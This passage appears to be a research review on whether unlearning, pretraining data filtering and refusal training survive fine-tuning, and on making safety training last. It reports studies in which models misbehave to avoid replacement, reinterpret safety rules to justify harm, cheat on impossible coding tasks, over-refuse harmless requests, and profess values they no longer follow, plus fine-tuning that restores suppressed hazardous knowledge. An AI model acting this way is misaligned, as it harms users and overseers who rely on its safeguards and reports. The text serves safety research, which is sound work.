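| Protection | Accuracy with protection | After 10 general biology examples | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
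| Unlearning (NPO) | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Guessing would give 25%, so all three protections brought the model's score close to chance. After fine-tuning on 10 examples, the RMU version got about 400 more questions right. Ten examples on another topic couldn't have taught it 400 answers, so the knowledge must still have been in the model. With 1,000 examples, all three versions recovered completely.

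The refusal-trained version recovered less than the RMU version, even though RMU was the leading unlearning method at the time. Łucki and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly hides knowledge, much as refusal training does. They also restored the RMU version's accuracy to 64.7% by suppressing certain patterns in its internal activity. This changed no weights and taught the model nothing new, so it is even better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

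These results come from one small model tested on multiple-choice questions. The training data, general biology, is also closely related to the suppressed subject, so the experiment is weaker evidence about training on unrelated data such as customer-service records.

#### Retraining on some facts and testing others

When a fact comes back after fine-tuning, it must have survived in the weights, unless the training data gave it away. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to rule that out:

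1. Choose a set of facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of 20th-century events.
2. Apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

For example, retraining the model on the fact that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't teach it the year of an unrelated earthquake. If it then gives the earthquake's year correctly, it must have kept that year through the unlearning, and the retraining only made it use such facts again.

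Some of the accuracy after retraining might come from practice with the question format. Deeb and Roger therefore retrained the original model in the same way and compared the two:

recovery rate = *U* / *O*

Here *U* is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, and *O* is the original model's. The tests covered three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B, with event years, exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. For all three methods, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other subjects by no more than 5%.

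The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates the recovery, because models get some answers right by guessing. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model scores 80% on four-option questions. An 88% recovery rate then means a score of 70.4%. Guessing alone would score about 25%, and subtracting that from both scores gives a recovery of 45.4 / 55, or about 83%, so most of the knowledge had still survived.

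Two checks support this reading. Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays and trained a model on four fifths of them. The model had never seen any of the birthdays before, and it scored at most 31.2% on the rest, so learning some of these facts hardly helps with the others. They also built a case in which they knew the facts had survived. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, which couldn't erase what was in the first. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83% on the others, so the test correctly detected the surviving knowledge.

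The results were different for facts the model had learned through ordinary fine-tuning. With the invented birthdays, two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, not much better than guessing. Many unlearning studies teach a model invented facts and then remove them. These studies could make a method look far more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining, where dangerous knowledge normally comes from.

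A low recovery rate wouldn't prove that the knowledge was deleted either. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a separate part of the model, so that recovering some facts wouldn't help recover the rest.

#### What later work on unlearning has changed

Harmless data can bring knowledge back even when it is on a different topic. An earlier benchmark seemed to show that data on the same topic worked better, but Yoon and colleagues found that the benchmark had given the on-topic data more training steps. When they equalised the steps, most of its advantage disappeared. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, "Lorem ipsum" filler text revived about as much knowledge as descriptions of the characters did.

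They then compared shared topic with shared sentence form. Their model had learned about 200 invented authors and unlearned 10 of them, and the test was whether it would again give those authors' full names. One set of training data had other facts about the same 10 authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in the same form as the test questions. To measure how alike two sentences are, the researchers counted the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

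similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sentence

The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the data about different authors and 0.23 for the data about the same authors. The data about different authors brought back more of the forgotten names with all three unlearning methods. In one case it restored them after a few steps, while the data about the same authors restored none even after many.

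Unlearning may have taught the model to avoid a certain form of answer more than the facts themselves, which would explain why practice with that form undid it. Consistent with this, Yoon and colleagues found that rewording the unwanted material in many ways before unlearning made it harder to revive. But the model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger's results suggest that this remedy may work less well for knowledge from pretraining.

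The reason unlearned knowledge can return is still unclear. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning makes a model less likely to express the knowledge but leaves intact the structure that holds it, so related harmless text can strengthen it again. This theory covers only knowledge the model learned in fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), which proposes a more robust unlearning method, describes the cause of the fragility as poorly understood.

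No method yet reliably removes knowledge from a model. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that neither its own method nor the older ones it tested were robust to fine-tuning. It also reports that the same unlearning change can be applied again after fine-tuning with little computation. Reapplying it lowered scores on hazardous biology, even for models that had just been trained on the hazardous material. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning and keeps the weights, but not with models that people have already downloaded.

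Another approach, which takes more compute, is to train a new model from scratch to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The new model doesn't inherit the weights that still hold the suppressed knowledge. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compared such copies with models trained without the unwanted data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite it as showing that a copy can match one of those models. Its experiments used models of at most 500 million parameters, so it isn't clear that this would work for a large one.

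### Knowledge that a model never learned

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether unrelated training can bring out knowledge that a developer kept out of pretraining. They fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, and the models' scores on the biothreat proxy questions didn't change. They gave the same training to unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous material. The training quickly undid that protection and brought back the suppressed knowledge.

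The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict version removed every flagged document. A milder version had a small language model review flagged documents in the last stage of pretraining and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

These models withstood 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, whereas several hundred steps or fewer had consistently undone earlier protections. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run more. Finding good training text may be the bigger obstacle. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than \$200,000 to produce, even though they are only a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge.

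#### Scores that rise without any new knowledge

Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a model knows. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above chance. O'Brien and colleagues therefore left out questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they scored each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that test.

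O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents full of deliberately false biology, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn, but the models' test scores often went up. False statements shouldn't teach correct answers, so the researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. A small rise in a test score after unrelated training is therefore weak evidence that any knowledge has returned.

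The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about published papers when the prompt included the paper's abstract, because they could read the answers there. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at this, but no combination of protections withstood both fine-tuning and an abstract in the prompt.

These were also weak models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered version got half of the public WMDP biology questions right, and none of the models was trained as a chatbot. The experiment shows that filtering can keep facts out of models like these, but it is less certain how well filtering would work for a much more capable model.

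#### Newer work on filtering

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, because a harmless document can contain a useful fragment. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English text. Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and used medicine as a safe substitute for a dangerous subject.

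One measure of the effect is how much computing power an ordinary model needs to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of what the filtered model had used with token filtering, and about 1/30 with document filtering. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams, with little loss on other subjects. Both kinds of filtering worked better as the models got larger, which is encouraging, though even the largest model was small, at 1.8 billion parameters.

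Filtered knowledge came back much faster in *DETER* than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. *DETER* filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data for a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model matched an unfiltered one after training on 0.1 million tokens of medical papers. It needed 2.09 million tokens if it had also been trained against medical text throughout pretraining.

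The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because "level" here means predicting the words of medical papers equally well. A model can get much better at that by learning the style of such papers without learning many facts, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of specific facts. The models also differed in size and subject, so neither number is a general estimate of how much training it takes to undo a filter. Both experiments used text on the missing subject, so they give no evidence that unrelated text would do the same.

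Filters also make mistakes, and a model can learn from the documents they miss. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to reduce this problem by steering knowledge of an unwanted subject into a chosen part of the model during pretraining, then erasing that part. When some documents were mislabeled, this method removed more unwanted knowledge than filtering did.

Developers already filter the training data of some models that work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary language. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's leaves out many viral proteins. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that nobody had tested how well this filtering withstands fine-tuning, and sets out to measure it in models of several sizes.

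### Why unrelated data can't supply a missing fact

The argument is a matter of information. Let *Y* be the missing fact, θ the model's weights after pretraining, and *D* the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning computes new weights *f*(θ, *D*) from the old weights and the data. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing narrows down another. Processing can't add information about *Y* that wasn't in the ingredients:

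*I*(*Y*; *f*(θ, *D*)) ≤ *I*(*Y*; θ, *D*)

If the weights and the data together contain no information about *Y*, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be too. The fine-tuned model can then guess *Y* no better than chance. Deeb and Roger use the same measure to define successful unlearning, after which the weights should carry no information about the answer.

*Position* (2026), a paper on how the same techniques could serve censors, concludes that a model can't generate information that was absent from pretraining unless later training or the prompt supplies it. This is right for an isolated fact, such as a stranger's birthday, but too strong for a fact that follows from others, because a filter may remove every statement of that fact and still leave plenty of evidence for it.

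### How much could a model work out?

A model can sometimes infer a fact that appears nowhere in its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of distances between known cities and five cities identified only by a number, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden ones, so no single distance was enough to identify a hidden city.

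When asked which city a number stood for, GPT-3.5 was right 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out the local food, which required first working out where the place was. It did this without writing any reasoning or seeing the distances again. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted.

The inference was still unreliable. Models could often define a simple mathematical function after training only on its inputs and outputs, but they did poorly on more complicated ones. When each example came from one of two unnamed functions, GPT-3.5 did better than chance at identifying the pair but was usually wrong. *Connecting the Dots* describes models of that time as unlikely to make the much harder inferences that would matter for safety.

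Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, trained GPT-4o on descriptions of invented chatbots. When they then showed it replies typical of one of them, GPT-4o correctly inferred the name of at least one chatbot. But Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that several models were poor at combining separately learned facts into new ones, and that training on examples of such reasoning didn't help much. They attribute this to trouble retrieving the facts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn to chain facts together without writing out the steps, but only with a lot of training data.

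These limits probably matter less for current models. In the distance experiment, GPT-3.5 had to answer without reasoning in writing, so it couldn't write down one fact and use it to find the next. Many newer models routinely reason this way. None of these experiments tested whether a strong reasoning model could reconstruct a subject that its developer had filtered out.

Whether a model can work out a fact it was never trained on also depends on the kind of fact. A model trained on enough chemistry might predict the outcome of a simple reaction that wasn't in its training data. It would be much less likely to predict a detail that people discovered only by trial and error, because general principles may leave many possibilities open.

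## What does this show about how safety training generalises, and can it be made to last?

A developer can't write an example refusal for every harmful request, so safety training works only if refusals learned on some requests carry over to others. They carry over unevenly. A model may answer a new version of a request it has learned to refuse, or it may refuse a harmless request that uses similar words.

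### Where learned refusals stop

*Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) found that models of the time often answered natural rewordings of requests they refused.

How well refusal training generalises also depends on how the training requests are phrased. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) taught refusals to three small models that had no earlier safety training. Some training sets used questions, such as how to break into a house. Others reworded the same questions as instructions, such as "Write a guide to breaking into a house." Models trained to refuse only questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse instructions.

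A model can also express decent opinions before it has learned to refuse harmful requests. A model trained without any safety examples usually gave an acceptable answer when asked whether it agreed with a hateful claim, but it wrote an argument for the claim when told to. The researchers also read its first 50 replies to a separate list of malicious instructions and judged 44 of them unsafe.

### Refusals that spread too far

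Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, argue that safety training makes models refuse harmless requests because most harmful requests are largely made of harmless words. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video". Training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model learns to associate these harmless phrases with refusing too.

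To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. They also had GPT-4o reword each harmless version three times, moving further from the original each time. They then taught refusals to a version of Llama 3 that hardly refused anything. The table shows how often it then refused the harmless requests.

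| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on refusals and harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Lightly reworded | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Reworded further | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Most distant wording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model refused less often as the wording became less like the training requests, but with the mixed training it still refused even the least similar versions nearly half the time.

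Refusals could spread even to requests that looked nothing like harmful ones. When the harmless examples were about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, the Llama model refused 96% of school maths problems and 99% of database queries. A Qwen model trained the same way refused 30% of the maths problems and 74% of the queries. When Xue and colleagues replaced the Alpaca data with 248 harmless examples built from the training requests, the Llama model's refusals fell to 1% for maths and 5% for database queries.

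The improvement came with a rise in compliance with the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, from 1.4% to 8.0%. The researchers write that their method brings unnecessary refusals below the original level, but in their figures, on all five harmless tests, the Llama model still refused more often than it had before training. On the hardest of these tests, it refused 59% of requests, compared with 17% before training.

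Still, 248 examples did much more than 22,000. The matched examples helped the model tell a harmful request from a harmless one with the same wording, while Alpaca gave it little help with this. The safe and unsafe readings in FalseReject's answers may work for the same reason.

### Refusals that come before safety training

Base models refuse some harmful requests even before safety training. The usual account, that safety training supplies the habit of refusing, is therefore too simple, though it roughly describes how developers use the stages of training. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests, each laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. On average, the models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones. Their chat versions refused 90% and 3%, respectively.

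In two of the three models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base and chat versions seemed to use the same refusal direction. Suppressing it in the base version removed nearly all refusals. Safety training had apparently strengthened a refusal direction that the base version already had.

One explanation is that recent pretraining text contains ChatGPT conversations, including refusals. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, is a partial check on this, because its web text predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but unlike the other models, it gave short, blunt replies or claimed not to understand. Suppressing the refusal direction didn't stop these refusals.

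Readers of the post also suggested that developers might have filtered the pretraining text or added artificial examples to it. One reader proposed testing Pythia, a model whose training is better documented. A co-author of the post then tried Pythia 12B, and it refused 13% of the requests. When the prompt also described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were claims that it couldn't help. Another reader pointed out that assistants in ordinary writing often turn down harmful instructions, and that a base model would probably write a "henchman" with fewer scruples.

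These tests are small, and their crude search for refusal phrases may count a weak model as refusing when it says it doesn't understand and is only confused. The results also fit poorly with Reblitz-Richardson's finding that most of OLMo-3's refusal signal was new after pretraining. Models probably vary a lot in how much of their refusing they learn in pretraining. But changing the description of the assistant raised Pythia's refusal rate from 13% to 100%, which is hard to explain unless refusing is partly a behaviour the model associates with a certain kind of character.

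### A habit or a character?

These results have two broad interpretations. The habit reading is that safety training adds a thin layer of refusals, which is quickly learned and lost, and leaves the model's underlying knowledge and abilities alone. The character reading is that a refusal is one expression of a broader assistant character, which includes opinions about harm and can remain after the refusals are gone.

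The view that refusal is a habit fits how quickly fine-tuning changes it. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 harmless examples removed most refusals and 10 safety examples restored them. The view also fits the importance of the first few words of a reply, and the fact that random noise removes refusals long before it ruins the model.

But it predicts that refusals should be fragile in general, and some are much tougher than others. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers started with a model that had lost its refusals and trained four safe versions of it. They then fine-tuned these, along with Meta's own Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 400 harmless conversations. On StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, one of the new versions went from 0.09 to 0.83 and another from 0.08 to 0.91, while Meta's model stayed at 0.12.

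All these models looked safe before the fine-tuning, so testing their refusals then would not have shown which ones would stay safe. The researchers suggest that the new safety was fragile because it came from a small add-on, but they didn't test this. The comparison used only 40 harmful requests, though the gap was very large. Meta's refusals also broke down when at least a fifth of the conversations were harmful, with every model scoring between 0.66 and 0.87.

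The view that safety training shapes a model's character explains two results that a habit of refusing doesn't. Some helpful-only models complied with a harmful request and then expressed regret, which makes sense if their opinions had survived the training that made them comply. Training on bad advice about cars can also change what a model says about money and power, which we would expect if the model had taken on a different character.

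The main difficulty with this view is that even when a model's character survives fine-tuning, it often doesn't prevent the harm. If refusals came directly from a model's opinions about harm, a model that still thought a request was harmful should still refuse it. Bianchi and colleagues' 2023 models also had acceptable opinions but followed malicious instructions.

It is also unclear how far good behaviour reflects a single character. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on a large set of tests for honesty, cheating, safety and similar qualities. If a single character lay behind all of these, models that did well on one test should do well on the others. The average rank correlation between tests was 0.107, which is weak but higher than chance would produce. The largest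 common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with the 15% to 21% expected by chance.

Both readings seem partly right. A model learns a lot about how a decent assistant talks and what it would disapprove of, and separately learns to act on this knowledge. The connection between the knowledge and the behaviour can be weak, and fine-tuning can break it without changing the model's opinions. If this is correct, a remedy has to protect that connection, and teaching a model better opinions won't be enough.

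### Four attempts to make safety last

*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) points out that repairing a model after fine-tuning requires knowing which model or examples caused the problem, and people rarely know this. It is therefore attractive to protect models before or during fine-tuning. The table shows what kind of later training researchers used to test four such protections.

| Remedy | Harmless data | Harmful data |
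|---|---|---|
| Mixing in safety examples | Yes | No |
| Protecting the refusal signal | Yes: maths, medicine and general instructions | Yes, but only 10 examples |
| Teaching the reasons for rules | No | No, though a later study used conflicting examples |
| Rewarding good traits in many fields | No | Yes: bad medical advice |

#### Adding safety examples

The simplest remedy is to include some refusals in the fine-tuning data. Bianchi and colleagues added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 instructions from Alpaca. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced it greatly. General ability hardly changed. LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on one reading test without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. But with 2,000, the model was too cautious in responding to more than half of 50 safe prompts, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

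In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) asked whether a company could use fewer safety examples by choosing them carefully. They sorted a pool of examples by subject and by what the reply did, and found that refusals of harmful requests helped more than other safe replies. Their best overall method took these refusals evenly from every subject. The table shows average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 4, after they trained LLaMA 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus these examples.

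| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Refusals from every subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The number of examples mattered much more than careful selection, which helped most at around 150 examples and made little difference by 500. The paper's headline claim is a 41% reduction from 0.05% extra data, but that percentage seems to be a mistake. The matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000 and still very little data. As in the earlier study, unnecessary refusals increased with the number of safety examples.

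These results mostly support the habit reading, since a few hundred demonstrations were enough to produce many refusals. They are weaker evidence that safety can last. Bianchi and colleagues started with models that had no safety training, and Pham and colleagues apparently did too in their main experiment, so they were using the examples to teach refusals more than to preserve them. When Mushtaq and colleagues mixed refusals into the training of a finished Qwen model, they prevented only part of the loss in safety. The examples also have to be included in each new round of fine-tuning, which nobody can enforce for a downloaded model.

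#### Protecting the refusal signal

*RefusalGuard*, from May 2026, tries to keep fine-tuning away from the part of a model's internal state that goes with refusing. Before fine-tuning, the researchers find a small set of refusal directions in the original model. They then add a penalty to the usual training objective:

total loss = task loss + λ × average of ‖*P*δ‖²

Here δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the internal state, and *P* keeps only the part of that change along the refusal directions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, for example, that there is one refusal direction and the training moves the state 3 units along it and 4 units at right angles to it. The penalty is λ × 3², and the 4 units add nothing to it. The model can therefore learn the task without penalty as long as its internal state doesn't move along the refusal directions.

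The table shows compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of data.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary add-on training | With the protection |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 36.0% | 3.5% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% |

With harmless data, the protected model was about two percentage points less accurate on the task it was learning. In the test with harmful examples, its maths accuracy was 67%, compared with 76% for the unprotected model.

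Much of the protection seems to come from the penalty itself. In a separate series of runs that varied only λ, compliance was 41% without the penalty, 12% with a moderate one, and 7%, the original level, with the strongest. Task scores fell from 78.1% to 74.9% over the same range. The drop in compliance supports the idea that damage to the refusal signal helps cause the loss of refusals.

The paper may overstate how well the remedy works, because its unprotected runs could have been unusually damaging. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found almost no lasting harm when they trained the same model on school maths. The low compliance rates are also hard to trust until someone explains why the paper's measures of safety conflict. After the maths training, the protected model reportedly refused 96.5% of AdvBench requests, but a judge gave 24% of its replies the highest or nearly the highest harmfulness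 score. Both figures could be right only if many replies counted as refusals and were still very harmful.

#### Teaching the reasons behind the rules

The remedies so far protect refusals directly. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), researchers in Anthropic's Fellows Program, instead tried to help models better understand why they should behave well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained base models on artificial documents discussing the rules for the model's behaviour and the reasons behind them, before training them on example conversations.

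A toy experiment shows how the documents can affect what a model learns from the examples. The researchers first trained one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed an assistant's cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

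In a later, more serious test, a model runs a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by doing harm. The documents explained, among other things, why fear of being shut down can distort judgement. Qwen2.5-32B misbehaved in 68% of cases originally and in 5% after training on the documents and the example conversations. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 54% to 7%. Training on example conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14% respectively.

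Explaining the rules also made Qwen2.5-32B less likely to reinterpret its safety policies to justify harm. It did this 20% of the time when given five rules without explanations. Adding more detailed rules reduced the rate to 12%, and adding explanations of similar length reduced it to 2%.

This is good evidence that reasons can help safety training generalise to new situations, as the character reading would predict. But Li and colleagues didn't report whether the improvement survives further fine-tuning, and a later study suggests it may not.

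Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which a model assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-minded charter. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the most profitable. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, favoured profit over the charter.

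The reversal is less surprising than it looks, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and only the 164 favoured one over the other. If each of the 164 raised the odds of profit over the charter by 10%, and the model treated them as independent evidence, together they would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁶⁴, or about six million. A model that learns from examples arguably should switch motives given that much evidence. But real fine-tuning data can also contain such hints without anyone intending them.

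More worryingly, the version that now pursued profit knew and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as the version that followed it. A developer who checked the model's values by asking about them would have missed the change. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, a model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable crew anyway.

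The documents also only partly taught models the rules that were missing from the example conversations. After training on examples for five of the charter's seven clauses, GLM followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't been trained on documents about the charter. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. In another test, with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of the rules made models follow the remaining rules less often. That data was harmless, so even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken what the documents taught.

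Most of these results come from one run each, and the developers of leading models may have better methods. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning, but also OpenAI research in which they tended to disappear when the model was trained to reason.

#### Rewarding good traits in many fields

OpenAI's study took the most direct approach to changing a model's character. Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote realistic conversations in 12 fields, including health, law and engineering, that tested 15 traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded replies that showed the traits. A comparison model had the same amount of training without the conversations.

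The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by 9.1 percentage points on average. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. When the trait-training conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Training on the same conversations but rewarding only general helpfulness had no significant benefit, so the improvement came from rewarding good traits.

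Part of the change was extra caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But when neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The researchers then trained the model to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on tests marked from 0 to 1, compared with a version of the model from before any reinforcement learning.

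| Test | Before reinforcement learning | After trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Health conversations | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Professional health questions | −0.30 | −0.21 |
| General misalignment | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| Questions about values | −0.46 | −0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's behaviour rules | −0.27 | −0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, but its behaviour on other subjects changed much less, as we would expect if trait training had made its good character harder to change.

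The two models in the table differ in more than the trait training. One had been through a great deal of reinforcement learning and the other hadn't, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have had the same effect. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the evidence preliminary. They also used only one kind of harmful data and no harmless data, and didn't measure whether the model would still refuse to give dangerous technical information afterwards.

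Stopping training earlier may also protect a model's character. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became malicious after narrow training on bad examples. In one case, 40 steps of training on insecure code made models misaligned, but stopping at step 8 kept them aligned and still good at the task. In some other cases, training had to stop at 75% to 87% of the model's progress on the task to keep it aligned, a trade-off the researchers considered worthwhile. So a change of character can come fairly late in training. But stopping early only works if the person training the model wants to keep it safe. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why defences against malicious fine-tuning wear away as training continues.
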